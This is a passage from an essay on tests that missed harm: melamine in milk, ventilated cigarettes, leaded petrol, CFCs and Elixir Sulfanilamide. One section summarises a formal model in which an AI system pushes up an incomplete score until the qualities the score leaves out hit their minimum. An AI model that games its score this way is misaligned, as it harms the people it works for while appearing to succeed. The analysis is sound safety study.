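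The next year the victims were children. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009) reports 294,000 cases in China, including 51,900 children who went to hospital and six who died. Melamine combines with uric acid to form kidney stones, and infants naturally have more uric acid than adults. Many also ate almost nothing but formula. At the melamine levels typical of the worst-affected brand, infants took in 40 to 120 times the daily amount that international experts later judged tolerable. Doctors who screened 2,085 children found stones in 348, only about a quarter of whom had symptoms.

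Parents noticed the harm before any authority did, and by December 2007 they were complaining to Sanlu, the dairy company that made the formula, about sick babies with discoloured urine. The first child died on 1 May 2008. Prosecutors said Sanlu's executives knew of the contamination by that month, according to JURIST's *China dairy executive pleads guilty in contaminated milk trial* (2008). Chinese authorities told the World Health Organization that the company detected melamine in June. Sanlu informed the local government in August, shortly before the Beijing Olympics, but the provincial government and the public learned of it only on 9 September. Fonterra, a New Zealand company that owned 43% of Sanlu, had meanwhile alerted its own government. Investigators later found melamine in formula from 22 manufacturers.

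The nine-month delay between the first complaints and the announcement was therefore due partly to a failure of detection and partly to concealment. The cause was easier to find than it would have been for a common disease, because kidney stones are rare in infants and the sick children had drunk the same brand.

### Tests that melamine does not fool

The Dumas test, the other standard way of measuring protein, burns the sample and measures the nitrogen it releases, so melamine inflates its result too. Other methods measure the protein more directly. Infrared analysis detects the recognisable pattern of light absorbed by the bonds that hold a protein together, and amino acid analysis measures the protein's building blocks. Dairy chemists can also separate the true protein from other sources of nitrogen before running Kjeldahl's test. IFT cites a description of this method from 2006, two years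 before the milk scandal. Laboratories could have caught the fraud with existing methods, but these generally cost more, took longer or needed careful calibration.

A laboratory can also test for melamine directly. Modern instruments detect a few parts per billion, but someone has to suspect melamine first. By 2008 Li's laboratory was checking for 21 possible contaminants, of which melamine was the latest addition, and Li accepted that no such list could be complete.

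IFT recommends checking that an ingredient contains what it should, because this can reveal adulterants nobody has thought of. This method is less sensitive than testing for a specific adulterant, since finding 900 parts per million of an impurity means telling 99.91% purity from 100%. IFT thinks this matters little in practice because fraud pays only when adulterants make up a large share of the product. Halving the cost of wheat gluten takes about 10% melamine. Milk is a harder case because the powder in Geng's milk came to less than 500 parts per million, which a general purity check could easily have missed, although a test for true protein would have shown the shortfall.

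In 2010 China tried to reduce the motive to cheat by lowering the minimum protein in raw milk from 2.95% to 2.8%. South China Morning Post's *Lower milk standard to ward off melamine use* quotes a dairy official who said that 75–90% of raw milk in some provinces had failed the old standard in 2007 and 2008. If so, most honest farmers there could not pass, even with healthy cows. But in The Dairy Site's *Dairy Safety Standards Trigger Debates*, Wang Dingmian, president of the Guangzhou Dairy Association, blamed the change on pressure from producers who wanted to cut costs. China Daily's *China lowers dairy protein levels to curb melamine* (2010) reports that authorities seized another 64 tonnes of melamine-tainted milk products that July, but the new standard was only weeks old and had hardly had time to work.

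### Low-tar cigarettes

Cigarette makers improved a health score while doing little for smokers' health. For decades, authorities rated cigarettes by having a machine smoke them and measuring the tar and nicotine it collected. Under the usual international standard, the machine takes a 35 ml puff every minute, according to *The influencing factors of health hazards of benzo[a]pyrene in cigarette mainstream smoke*. Manufacturers put tiny ventilation holes around the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke. The machine kept puffing at the same rate, so it collected less tar.

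The standard test doesn't match how people smoke. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco* explains that smokers adjust their puffing, sometimes without realising it, to get the nicotine they want. They may inhale more deeply, puff more often or cover the filter's ventilation holes. A stricter Canadian method allows for this by blocking the holes and taking a 55 ml puff every 30 seconds, which draws about three times as much smoke per minute as the standard test. *Mouth-Level Intake of Benzo[a]pyrene from Reduced Nicotine Cigarettes* reports that Vogue Slims, a heavily ventilated brand, had low readings on the standard test but readings similar to other brands' on the Canadian one.

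A study of Japanese men, *Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake*, compared the nicotine figure on the packet with cotinine, a breakdown product of nicotine, in the smokers' urine.

| Nicotine per cigarette, from the packet | Cotinine in urine (ng per mg of creatinine) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mg | 535 |
| 0.5 mg on average | 770 |
| 1.1 mg on average | 1,010 |

The strongest cigarettes had eleven times as much nicotine as the weakest, according to their packets, but the men who smoked them took in less than twice as much as the men who smoked the weakest. Even that difference may overstate the benefit of weaker cigarettes, since the men chose their own brands and those who wanted less nicotine may have preferred the weaker ones.

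*Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy* recounts that in 1966 the US Public Health Service concluded that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine would probably do less harm. Scoring cigarettes on tar and nicotine seemed sensible at first, and it would have been if people had kept smoking in the same way.

Cigarette smoke was already deadly before the smoking machine was used to test it, whereas the nitrogen test gave producers a reason to add a new poison to food. The ventilation holes made the danger of smoking look smaller. They could still have increased the total harm by reassuring people who would otherwise have quit. In the Japanese study, smokers of weaker cigarettes were more inclined to give up, so these products did attract people who were thinking of stopping. But the study cannot show how many would have stopped without weaker cigarettes.

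### A model of what a score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when pushing up an incomplete score must eventually do harm. They have AI systems in mind, but the mathematics applies equally to a dairy. Their model makes four main assumptions:

- People care about several qualities, and more of any of them is better.
- The qualities compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.
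- The score counts some of the qualities and leaves out at least one.
- Whoever or whatever is optimising keeps going until the score is as high as it can get.

Suppose a cheesemaker has 100 hours to divide between flavour, which buyers can judge, and cleanliness, which they cannot. Each quality is worth the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hours add the most. The score is flavour alone, and the true value is flavour plus cleanliness.

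| Hours on flavour | Hours on cleanliness | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 84 | 4.0 | 13.2 |
| 36 | 64 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 81 | 19 | 9.0 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

At first, tuning to the score makes the cheese better, because the cheesemaker had been neglecting flavour. After the halfway point, the true value falls while the score keeps rising. Moving the last 19 hours from cleaning to flavour raises flavour by 1.0 and lowers cleanliness by 4.4.

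Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, every quality missing from the score ends up at its minimum. If any hours were still going on cleanliness, moving them to flavour would raise the score, so the process would not have settled. In the example the damage stops there, because cleanliness cannot fall below zero. Their second theorem is that if going to extremes in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted quality can fall far enough, the true value will eventually drop below any level one chooses. The first condition holds if returns diminish as they do in the table and costs do not shrink to nothing.

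The model fits some of the historical cases better than others. Cleanliness and flavour compete for the cheesemaker's time, much as real protein and profit compete for a dairy's money. The lead in Devon's millstones involved no trade-off with anything drinkers tasted, so the model gives no reason to blame their preferences. The last assumption is also strong, since real producers often stop well short of the maximum. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the model among works that propose limiting how hard an AI system optimises, which amounts to stopping partway down the table.

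Melamine and ventilated filters also differ from the model because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the score measures the included qualities correctly. The cheesemaker in the example above does produce better flavour, whereas melamine raises the protein reading without adding any protein. In these two cases, the score is wrong about what it includes as well as incomplete. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that failure can have causes other than omission in theory too. If a score gives even a small reward for a step towards a goal, the best strategy can be to stay at that step and never reach the goal.

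Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The optimiser could leave unchanged every quality the score omits, though that is difficult when nobody has a full list of them. Or people could regularly revise the score to include whatever they currently care about most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the second remedy works if the optimiser makes changes slowly compared with the revisions and never wastes resources. If it can waste resources, a tiny gain in the score could come with an enormous loss elsewhere, as can happen with poisons, and the only safe choice is to switch the system off at once.

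To revise the score, people also need to see how the qualities it leaves out are changing. In the model, people observe everything that has happened so far. But parents and dairies could not see melamine in the milk, and the list of contaminants grew only after something had gone wrong.

### Which cases were gaming, and who knew

Adding melamine was clearly gaming, because suppliers exploited a known flaw in the nitrogen test and the product lacked the protein that the reading indicated. Putting borax in smelly ham was gaming too. Sweetening wine with lead is closer to selection error, because drinkers got the sweetness they wanted, and the lead sweetened the wine whether or not the winemaker knew of Dioscorides' warning. For cigarettes, it depends on what the manufacturers knew. In 2006 the US federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had known smokers compensate and had still marketed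 low-tar brands as less harmful, so the later years of that trade were gaming too.

A seller can know that a trick fools a test without knowing that it hurts people, and many of those who sold melamine probably believed it was safe. A feed company manager told the Associated Press in 2007 that the firm had used it for about 15 years and that the right quantity would not harm animals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Melamine used commonly in Chinese animal feed*. The manager had an obvious motive to say so, but the science at the time was fairly reassuring. Melamine has low acute toxicity, and it takes a single dose of more than 3,000 mg per kilogram of body weight to kill half of a group of rats. A US study in 1983 had found that large amounts caused bladder stones in rats, but the International Risk Governance Council doubts that Chinese producers knew of it.

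That excuse became much weaker in 2007. The pet deaths were international news by the spring, and China banned melamine in food that April. Some people in the trade may still not have known, because Chinese newspapers printed little about the recall and dealers sold melamine as "protein powder". Even in September 2008, Jiang, who had spent years investigating adulteration, said that the powder "could be melamine" but that he had not looked into it.

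By the summer of 2008, Sanlu's executives could not plead ignorance, because they had complaints about sick babies and a laboratory result that explained the illnesses. Prosecutors said that before the company told the government, melamine levels in some products rose to 100 times those first detected.

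## Leaded petrol, CFCs and whether the hazard was unknown

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, developed two products that did harm across the world. In 1921 he discovered that a lead compound stopped car engines knocking, and in 1928 he introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as safe gases for refrigerators. These products are the two mistakes in the title of The New York Times' *The Brilliant Inventor Who Made Two of History's Biggest Mistakes* (2023). Both did well on the tests of their day. Scientists warned about the lead before it went on sale, but nobody suspected CFCs for 45 years.

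### How lead stopped engine knock

A petrol engine draws fuel and air into a cylinder, squeezes the mixture with a piston and lights it with a spark. Squeezing harder gets more work out of the same fuel. In an idealised engine, the share of the heat that becomes work is

efficiency = 1 − 1 / r^0.4

where r is the compression ratio, the factor by which the piston shrinks the mixture. Raising r from 4 to 8 increases the ideal efficiency from 43% to 56%. Real engines did far worse. Charles Kettering, Midgley's boss, told a government conference in 1925 that cars used only about 5% of the energy in their petrol, according to the verbatim record, the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925).

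Knock was the obstacle to higher compression. Normally a flame spreads smoothly outwards from the spark. In a hot, highly compressed mixture, the fuel the flame has not yet reached can ignite all at once, which makes a hammering noise and can damage the engine.

Kettering's laboratory tried one additive after another and kept those that quietened the engine. Iodine worked at a concentration of 3% and aniline at 2%, but neither was available in large enough quantities. Heavier elements generally worked better, so the researchers tried lead. Tetraethyl lead, a liquid that dissolves in petrol, stopped knock at about one part in 1,300. Kettering admitted that nobody fully understood why. Chemists later found that the compound breaks up in the heat and forms particles of lead oxide, which remove the reactive fragments that cause knock.

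The lead oxide also fouled the spark plugs. The researchers solved this by adding a bromine compound, which turned the lead into lead bromide. The lead bromide left with the exhaust, so more of the lead ended up in the street.

The knock test favoured lead, much as tasting favoured the confectioner's poisonous glaze, but the researchers could have chosen alcohol. In October 1921 Midgley drove a car on a blend containing 30% alcohol to an engineers' meeting, where he praised alcohol's "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages". One disadvantage was the price, which he put at two dollars a gallon for alcohol made from farm waste. Environmental History's *Ten myths about leaded gasoline* adds that the company wanted an additive it could patent. In 1933 US government tests found that petrol with 20% alcohol performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol, but Needleman and Gee record that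 nobody published the report. Lead won because it stopped knock, a tiny amount was enough, and its makers could control the supply.

### The warnings of 1922 and the deaths of 1924

In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the US Public Health Service that tetraethyl lead would be "a serious menace to the public health". He predicted that lead dust would hang in the air near the ground on busy roads. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, an assistant surgeon general asked for experiments, but the director of the division that would have done them objected. He said they might take a year and would have little practical value, because ordinary use of the fuel should show whether it was dangerous. He suggested relying on the industry for data.

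The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, then wrote to the industrialist Pierre du Pont to ask whether anyone had considered the effect on public health. Midgley replied that the question had received "very serious consideration", although "no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect. Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923 under the name Ethyl, which did not mention lead.

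The first victims of leaded petrol were the workers who made it. Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five of the 49 workers in a unit at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, died, and another 35 suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Reporters then uncovered earlier deaths at General Motors' site in Dayton, Ohio, and at a DuPont plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, which workers called the House of Butterflies because so many of them hallucinated insects. Environmental History counts 17 direct deaths in all. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned the fuel.

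Concentrated tetraethyl lead passes through the skin and lungs and can damage the brain within days, whereas the lead in exhaust is a dust that builds up in the body over years. The factories' own checks missed the danger from the concentrate. Midgley said at the 1925 conference that supervisors had watched for the usual signs of lead poisoning, which appeared only after a worker was already seriously ill.

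When the danger killed people within days, the manufacturers could fix it. At the same conference, a DuPont manager said that the company had corrected its faulty ventilation, reopened its newest unit in March 1925, and since made 50,000 pounds of tetraethyl lead there without any worker showing symptoms. The manager had reason to present the record favourably, but the account is plausible. Trial and error worked against the visible hazard, but the factory repairs did nothing about the lead in the exhaust. They even helped the industry argue that the problem had been factory discipline and was now solved.

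### The animal study

General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust from leaded petrol on animals, because the public would trust the government's name more than the company's. The company gradually gained control over how the results were reported. An agreement of September 1923 left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 the Bureau had to submit manuscripts for comment, and two months later the newly formed Ethyl Corporation obtained the right of "comment, criticism, and approval". Bureau officials also avoided the word "lead" in their letters.

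The researchers exposed monkeys, dogs, rabbits, guinea pigs and pigeons to diluted exhaust 188 times over about eight months, for three or six hours at a time. They reported that the animals grew normally, kept their appetites, developed no lead line on the gums and stored no detectable lead. The Bureau released these findings the day after the fifth Bayway worker died, and newspapers reported that the public was in no danger. The Secretary of the Interior later said that people had taken a progress report as final.

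Cecil Drinker, who edited the *Journal of Industrial Hygiene*, and David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School, thought the study used too few animals for too short a time. Wiley's trials of preservatives had the same two weaknesses. The short duration matters more with a poison that builds up in people's bodies over a lifetime.

The air in the chamber contained 0.0045 mg of lead per cubic foot, or about 160 micrograms per cubic metre. That was about a hundred times the level in Philadelphia in 1977, when leaded petrol was still widely used and the city's air contained 1.3 to 1.6 micrograms. The dose was less of a problem than what the researchers looked for. Neither their measurements nor the monkeys' healthy appetites would have revealed a slight loss of intelligence.

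The Bureau also ran a harsher trial, with five times the usual amount of lead in the fuel. Some animals of every species stored lead, roughly in proportion to how long they had breathed the exhaust. After six months, 10.5% of the dust on the chamber floor was lead. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had refused to work on the industry's terms, said garages could expect the same.

### The conference of 1925 and the committee of 1926

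The Surgeon General brought the two sides together in Washington on 20 May 1925. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, argued that 27 months of public use should have produced some poisonings by then if the fuel was dangerous. Few people knew that he was a paid consultant to Ethyl. An absence of poisonings after 27 months would be some evidence against a fast poison, but almost none against one that acts slowly.

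Henderson had predicted this difficulty. Lead poisoning, he said, would "come on so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Rosner and Markowitz place the remark at the conference, while *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* dates it to a speech a month earlier. Alice Hamilton, a leading American expert on lead, pointed out that inspectors could control a factory but not a whole country. A doctor who had treated the Bayway workers reported that some had lead in their stools but no symptoms, and wondered how many others were poisoned without anyone knowing.

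Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist working for the industry, described an experiment in which he had put leaded petrol on the skin of some guinea pigs and left others untreated. When he killed a few from each group, the untreated animals contained about 90% as much lead as the treated ones. They had spent the winter in a room that also held old tetraethyl lead cans, and draughts and attendants' feet had spread the dust. Kehoe considered the experiment spoiled, but Henderson thought it fairly illustrated what would happen wherever people kept tetraethyl lead.

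The Surgeon General had no power to ban the fuel whatever the evidence showed. Henderson observed that the law would have covered petrol if it had been a food. Ethyl had already suspended sales, and the conference asked for a committee of independent scientists to investigate.

The committee had about seven months. It examined 252 men:

| Group | Leaded petrol | Unleaded petrol |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 77 | 36 |
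| Garage and filling station workers | 57 | 21 |

The other 61 worked in factories with heavy lead dust and served as a comparison. In January 1926 the committee found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its sale and use.

The committee's verdict was narrower than the industry later made it sound. It had studied working men, none of whom had used the fuel for more than about two years, and no children. Its members warned that wider use might create conditions "very different from those studied by us", and that longer exposure might cause chronic disease "of a less obvious character". They wanted Congress to pay for continued research.

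Congress never funded the studies. Kehoe wrote that they should continue at the industry's expense, and the industry paid for nearly all of them for about four decades. The Public Health Service recommended a limit of 3 cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead per gallon, or one part in about 1,260. This was almost exactly the strength of the most concentrated mixture already on sale, so Ethyl had no trouble accepting it.

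### Kehoe, Patterson and "normal" lead

Kehoe became the leading American authority on lead, working in a laboratory that Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors had paid to set up. In his early studies he compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others at the same plant who did not, and found lead in the excreta of both groups. He concluded that lead was naturally present in everyone and that finding it was therefore not a sign of poisoning.

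His critics replied that the second group had breathed the same factory air. The flaw is easy to see in symbols. Suppose harm is k times the amount of lead a person absorbs. Everyone absorbs a background amount B, the handlers absorb an extra x, and the comparison group absorbs an extra y. The difference in harm between the groups is

k(B + x) − k(B + y) = k(x − y)

The background, B, cancels out, so the comparison cannot detect the harm it does, however great. If x and y are nearly equal, the comparison will not detect the factory's contribution either.

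Kehoe accepted the criticism and went to a farming village outside Mexico City to find people with no exposure to industry. He found lead there too, in the food, the utensils and the villagers' excreta. For the rest of his career he treated this as proof that such levels of lead were natural and harmless. He had shown only that lead was common, not that it was natural or that natural levels were harmless.

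Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, refuted the first step. He was measuring lead isotopes in rocks and meteorites to calculate the age of the Earth, which he put at about 4.5 billion years, but lead from the surroundings kept getting into his samples. He built an exceptionally clean laboratory to keep it out, then began investigating where it came from. He and his colleagues measured lead in deep-sea fish, ancient human remains and layers of Greenland ice dated by their depth. They eventually concluded that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as people had before industry.

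Patterson's 1965 paper proposed calling current lead levels "typical" and reserving "natural" for levels before human pollution. Kehoe, whom the journal asked to review it, thought Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology but recommended publication so that others could demolish the argument in public. According to Needleman and Gee, Patterson lost long-standing contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute after he refused research money from Ethyl.

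At Senate hearings in 1966, Kehoe maintained that nobody had ever been able to avoid absorbing lead. Patterson testified a week later that natural processes moved about 10,000 tonnes of lead a year, while people released millions of tonnes. But he could not show that typical levels made anyone ill. He argued that harm probably increased smoothly with dose, and that the convulsions doctors recognised were only the most severe effects. This inference was reasonable but still needed evidence from people.

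### What low doses do to children

Herbert Needleman supplied that evidence. Blood mainly reflects recent exposure to lead, so a child who absorbed a lot at two may have a normal blood test at seven, but teeth retain the lead. Needleman collected baby teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. His 1979 study compared 58 children whose teeth had high lead levels with 100 whose teeth had low levels. None had obvious lead poisoning. The high-lead group scored about 4.5 points lower on an IQ test, and teachers reported more distraction and disorder among children with more lead.

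Industry scientists called the difference small, and for one child it is, but it matters a great deal across a population. If IQs follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a 5-point fall in the average raises the share below 70 from 2.3% to 4.8% and cuts the share above 130 from 2.3% to 1.0%.

Needleman's study could not settle the matter alone, because poorer families often live in places with more lead, and no statistical adjustment removes such differences with certainty. Lead companies accused him of fraud, but investigations cleared him. Studies that followed children from birth provided stronger support. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled seven of these, covering 1,333 children. IQ fell by 3.9 points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, and by only another 1.9 points over the next 10 micrograms. Nobody in 1925 had predicted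 that lead would do the most damage per microgram at the lowest levels.

US health authorities also slowly lowered the level at which they considered a child's blood lead elevated, from 60 micrograms per decilitre in the 1960s to 30 during the 1970s and 3.5 now.

### The phase-out

General Motors first turned against lead to protect catalytic converters, not because of health evidence. In 1970 the company announced that it would fit converters to meet new pollution laws, and lead ruins the platinum in them. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency worried that lead would return if someone invented a converter that tolerated it, so they pressed for a separate limit to protect health. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, describe drafting the rule, which the agency issued in December 1973. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won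 at first, but in 1976 an appeals court upheld the rule, holding that the law allowed regulators to act before harm was certain.

Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. If petrol's contribution to blood lead also fell by half, petrol had been supplying nearly three-quarters of the total (37 ÷ 50). That estimate is probably somewhat high, because canners were also using less lead solder. The fall was still strong evidence against Kehoe, because the blood lead level he had called normal dropped as soon as refiners used less lead.

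The United States fully banned leaded petrol for cars in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021, according to a history in The Conversation.

Estimates of the damage have grown as researchers have learned more about low doses. The Nation cited a 1985 government estimate of up to 5,000 American deaths a year from lead-related heart disease. In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues calculated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points, or 824 million points in total. In a study published in December 2024, the same group attributed 151 million additional cases of mental disorder in the United States to childhood lead exposure. Both calculations start from measured blood lead, much but not all of which came from petrol, and the link between lead and mental disorder is less well established than the link with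 IQ. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, estimates that worldwide millions of children suffered damage to their intelligence or behaviour and millions of adults died early.

### CFCs

Refrigerators of the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide. These were poisonous, flammable or both, and leaks killed people in their homes. Midgley and his colleagues looked for a non-toxic, non-flammable gas that boiled at the right temperature, and chose compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated one to the American Chemical Society by inhaling it and blowing out a candle with it.

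The demonstration was honest, since CFCs are non-toxic at ordinary concentrations and do not burn. They also saved lives. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, foams and spray cans, all of which eventually release the gas.

In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock reported finding a CFC in the air wherever he sailed between Britain and Antarctica, and wrote that such gases posed "no conceivable hazard". Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what eventually became of them. CFCs do not dissolve in rain or react with anything in the lower atmosphere, so they drift upwards for decades. High in the stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Molina and Rowland described in 1974 what would follow:

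Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule in the first reaction and becomes free again in the second. One atom can destroy around 100,000 ozone molecules before some other reaction removes it. Ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so a thinner ozone layer would lead to more cancers.

CFCs passed Midgley's tests because they react with almost nothing, so they do not poison people or catch fire. This also made them dangerous, because they survive long enough to reach the stratosphere. The harm from CFCs is therefore closer to selection error than to an incidental hazard. However, the tests did not favour chlorine itself, and chemists later found fairly safe refrigerants without it.

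In 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported direct evidence of large losses, measured from the ground. Ozone over their station each October had fallen by about a third since the 1960s, from around 300 Dobson units to around 200. (At ground-level pressure, 100 units would form a layer one millimetre thick.) Nobody had predicted this, and Molina and Rowland's reactions implied a gradual loss over the whole planet. To explain the Antarctic loss, researchers had to discover that ice clouds in the polar winter turn chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that attack ozone when the sun returns.

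An American satellite's software flagged ozone readings below 180 units as suspect but kept them, so the popular story that it threw away evidence of the hole for years is mostly wrong. Richard McPeters, a member of the NASA team, later explained that in 1984 he and his colleagues noticed the flagged readings clustering over Antarctica. They checked them against a ground station at the South Pole, which was mistakenly reporting normal ozone. They had submitted a conference paper on the low readings before the British results appeared. The delay was therefore a matter of months, and both the software's cutoff for plausible readings and the faulty ground measurement contributed to it.

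Governments then moved quickly. In September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, and later amendments replaced the cut with a ban. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level by about 2066.

### Which hazard was hidden

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth calls the problems with leaded petrol "nonobvious" and argues that only a large test lasting decades would have revealed them. The first claim does not fit the record. Before the fuel went on sale, Clark described how lead from exhaust would end up in street dust. Cumming knew that lead accumulates, and Henderson foresaw that the damage would be hard to notice. Leaded petrol was therefore not an unknown hazard by the definition used here.

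People knew lead was poisonous, but nobody in 1925 could have said that the small amount in ordinary street air would lower a child's IQ by several points. The reader who told Wentworth that the inventors knew the fuel was harmful was right about the workers but claimed too much about the public. Midgley certainly knew he had no data. He and his employers sold the product without finding out whether it would harm the public, and for decades the industry had little reason to pay for research that might answer the question.

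Wentworth's claim about testing is better supported. No laboratory study of the Bureau's kind would have found the effect, and measuring it in children required children who had grown up with the fuel. But that need not have taken half a century. Standardised intelligence tests had been available since 1916, and the 1926 committee asked for the kind of long study that might have used them. Such a study might still have failed because the lead measurements of the time were crude. The first ten or fifteen years of delay were probably hard to avoid, but most of the remaining delay was probably avoidable.

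The same reader was right to suggest CFCs as a better example of an unexpected harm. *The Eco-Illogical Cycle and Climate Change* draws the same contrast, noting that people identified the problem with lead almost at once. In 1928 nobody could measure CFCs in the air, and nobody knew that chlorine destroys ozone in a repeating cycle, so even a conscientious company would not have known what to test. There were no warnings about CFCs for Midgley to ignore, although the systematic review of lead in petrol describes CFCs as the same error as lead.

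| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| On sale | 1923 | about 1930 |
| Someone explains how it could harm the public | 1922 | 1974 |
| Researchers measure the harm | 1979 | 1985 |
| First major limit to protect health | 1973 (US) | 1987 (treaty) |
| Years from explanation to limit | 51 | 13 |

After experts explained the hazards, leaded petrol stayed in use longer than CFCs, even though experts had foreseen the danger of lead and the danger of CFCs surprised everyone. Two cases cannot establish a rule, and CFCs were easier to give up because a few companies made most of them and substitutes were in sight. But the comparison supports the view of Markowitz, Rosner and Michaels that the main obstacle with leaded petrol was that nobody with the power to act did so.

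CFCs fit Wentworth's imagined fusion generator much better than leaded petrol does, because they worked exactly as their makers promised and nobody thought to ask whether they would damage the ozone layer. They also partly support his critics, since people found the fault and acted before most of the damage occurred. Luck played a part, because Rowland and Molina were following their curiosity about a gas that had been called harmless by the scientist who first detected it in the air. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry with them, pointed out that industry might have used bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, and Crutzen thought it would have caused an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before anyone knew enough to explain it.

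## Elixir Sulfanilamide, thalidomide and whether a test of the day would have caught the harm

In 1928 no test could have shown Midgley that CFCs were harmful. Drug makers had a better chance of avoiding two later disasters. Testing Elixir Sulfanilamide on a few laboratory animals before it went on sale in 1937 would have shown that it was a deadly poison. The maker of thalidomide, a sedative launched in West Germany in 1957, never gave it to pregnant animals, but toxicologists still disagree about what such a test would have shown.

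### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In June 1937, a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which doctors had been safely using as tablets and powder to treat streptococcal infections. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts how the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance and found them satisfactory. Massengill then sent out 633 shipments without testing whether the mixture was poisonous, which was legal at the time.

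Diethylene glycol damages the kidneys. Patients, many of them children with sore throats, stopped passing urine and suffered severe pain, vomiting and convulsions for one to three weeks. More than 100 people died in 15 states.

The first shipments went out in early September. On 11 October the American Medical Association heard from doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that an unfamiliar sulfanilamide medicine had killed several people. Its laboratory identified the solvent as the poison, and the association warned the public through newspapers and radio. Massengill telegraphed more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to ask for the product back, but did not say that it could kill until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, insisted. Nearly all the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists then searched for the bottles. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, and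 those six gallons caused all the deaths.

Trial and error worked quickly here. Doctors raised the alarm about five weeks after the first shipments, as the victims had fallen ill soon after taking a new medicine with a distinctive name. Some people still hid what they knew. A South Carolina doctor told an inspector that five patients had received the elixir and none had died, but the inspector found that four of the doctor's patients had died. The FDA could seize the product only on a technicality, because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol and it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency could not have acted. Congress closed this gap in 1938.

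The company's owner, Samuel Massengill, said he and his chemists could not have foreseen the results. But several medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol was toxic and could damage the kidneys, although Watkins seems not to have known this. Ballentine argues that a few simple animal tests would have shown the elixir could kill. Because the poison acted within weeks, such tests need not have taken much more than a month.

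Watkins chose diethylene glycol because it dissolved the drug, which was the one requirement he was working on. The case is therefore closer to selection error than to an incidental hazard. The checks on flavour and smell only failed to detect the poison.

Diethylene glycol, the solvent in Elixir Sulfanilamide, still kills people. In October 2025, *India Mourns as 14 Children Fall Victim to Toxic Cough Syrup* (Tomas, 2025) reported that at least 14 children under five had died after taking Coldrif, a syrup that contained it. By the following June, when India restricted the sale of cough syrups, the number of deaths reported for that October had risen to at least 20, according to *Los jarabes para la tos que han matado 20 niños* (Ensegundos.do, 2026). *Killer cough syrups, zero accountability* (Goyal and Raju, 2026) investigated three drug companies and found a pattern of delayed accountability,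 legal loopholes and regulatory failures. Laboratories could already identify diethylene glycol in 1937, so the lack of a test cannot explain deaths from it today.

### How thalidomide appeared to have no lethal dose

In the 1950s many people took barbiturates to sleep, and an overdose could kill them. In 1956 Kunz, Keller and Mückter, researchers at the West German company Chemie Grünenthal, reported a sedative that seemed to avoid this danger.

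Ruthenberg (2016), in *About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy*, describes the researchers' main experiment. They hung a cage from a spring, attached a platinum wire to it and put eight male mice inside. Whenever the mice moved, the wire dipped into sulphuric acid and completed an electric circuit, and the current released hydrogen. The more the mice moved, the more hydrogen the researchers collected. Eight undrugged mice produced nearly 6 ml a minute.

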